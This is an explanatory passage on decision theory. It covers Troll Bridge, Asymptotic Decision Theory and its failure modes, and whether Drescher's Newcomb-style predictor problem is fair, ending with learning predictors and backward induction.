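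Demski also thinks that his method fails a problem called Troll Bridge, although he says he hasn't checked the proof in detail. In this problem, an agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses only as an experiment. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if this statement were provable, it would be true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the statement outright, and it will never cross except in experiments, even though crossing for ordinary reasons would be safe. Choosing a policy earlier only delays the problem, because the early stage also gets longer from round to round, and the agent eventually finds the proof during it.

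*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a way for an agent to choose a strategy without needing to experiment. The agent starts with a list of models, each of which gives the payoff of every possible strategy. It discards models that are wrong about the payoff of its own behaviour, picks the remaining model whose best strategy has the highest payoff, and follows that strategy. In Drescher's problem, the correct model assigns $1,000,000 to "always take one box" and $1,000 to "always take both", because it puts the same strategy into both the predictor and the agent. If the agent comes to use this model, it will settle on taking one box.

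This depends on having a short enough list. With infinitely many models, an agent could keep pressing a button that gives it an electric shock. One model predicts that the button will start giving rewards after the first shock, another after the second, and so on for ever. If the agent always picks the most promising model, it will never stop pressing. Even with a finite list, the method isn't guaranteed to produce good results. The original paper included a theorem that the agent would do at least as well as any of the strategies it considers, but the post gives a counterexample. The post replaces the theorem with a narrower conjecture, which its author suspects is false but tried and failed to prove or disprove.

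### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well if the world punishes agents for using it. Leong asks whether Drescher's problem is unfair in this way. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends only on what the agent chooses, not how it reaches that choice. In Drescher's version, the method matters too, because the predictor can follow only agents that are simple enough.

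How much this matters depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that gives up after N steps penalises agents that think slowly, even if they always end up taking one box. The ZFC predictor is more lenient. If an agent simulated it completely and then took one box anyway, the predictor could prove this in advance and would fill the opaque box. With this predictor, an agent loses money because of how it uses the simulation, which seems a fair thing for a predictor to respond to.

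The replies to Leong disagree about whether fairness is the right question. One commenter thinks a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and that this one captures part of what happens in bargaining. Leong answers that the real world can be unfair. Another commenter has defined several classes of fair problems, none of which includes this one. A third suggests imagining a long series of such problems with a logical inductor as the predictor. The inductor would eventually learn what the agent does, however the agent's program was written, so only the agent's policy would matter.

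A problem can be unfair even if agents that make the same choice get the same payoff. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives an example called the "Evil" problem. An agent may take one of two boxes, one of which is shiny and is itself worth $10. The predictor works out which box a follower of one particular theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. Followers of that theory can get at most $10. Any other agent can work out which box a follower would take and choose the one with the money. In a fairer version, the predictor predicts the choice of whichever agent is choosing, and no agent gets more than $10.

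Demski and colleagues consider it unfair to punish an agent for the details of how it thinks, so they explicitly assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same outward behaviour. Under this fairness assumption, they prove that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof is of little help with a predictor that gives up after N steps, because a slow agent might gain by rewriting itself to decide sooner.

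A more basic objection is that a weak enough predictor isn't really predicting. Suppose a program has only one instruction, to leave the opaque box empty, and its programmer adds a note saying it does this because the agent will take both boxes. The note is true if the agent simulates the program and takes both. But the agent would gain nothing by taking only the opaque box, since the program would leave it empty for anyone. Drescher's predictor does respond to how agents decide, but many predictors could fall between these two, and it is hard to say how weak one must be before an agent should ignore it.

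One answer is to consider only predictors that learn from what the agent does. If the predictor simply expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking one box costs the agent $1,000 this round but puts $1,000,000 in the box in the next. Even an agent that follows CDT will then take one box, however well it can simulate the predictor. But in a last round that both sides know about, the agent's choice can't affect any later round, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor can also foresee this, it leaves the box empty in that round whatever the agent did in the round before. The agent then has no reason to take one box in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.
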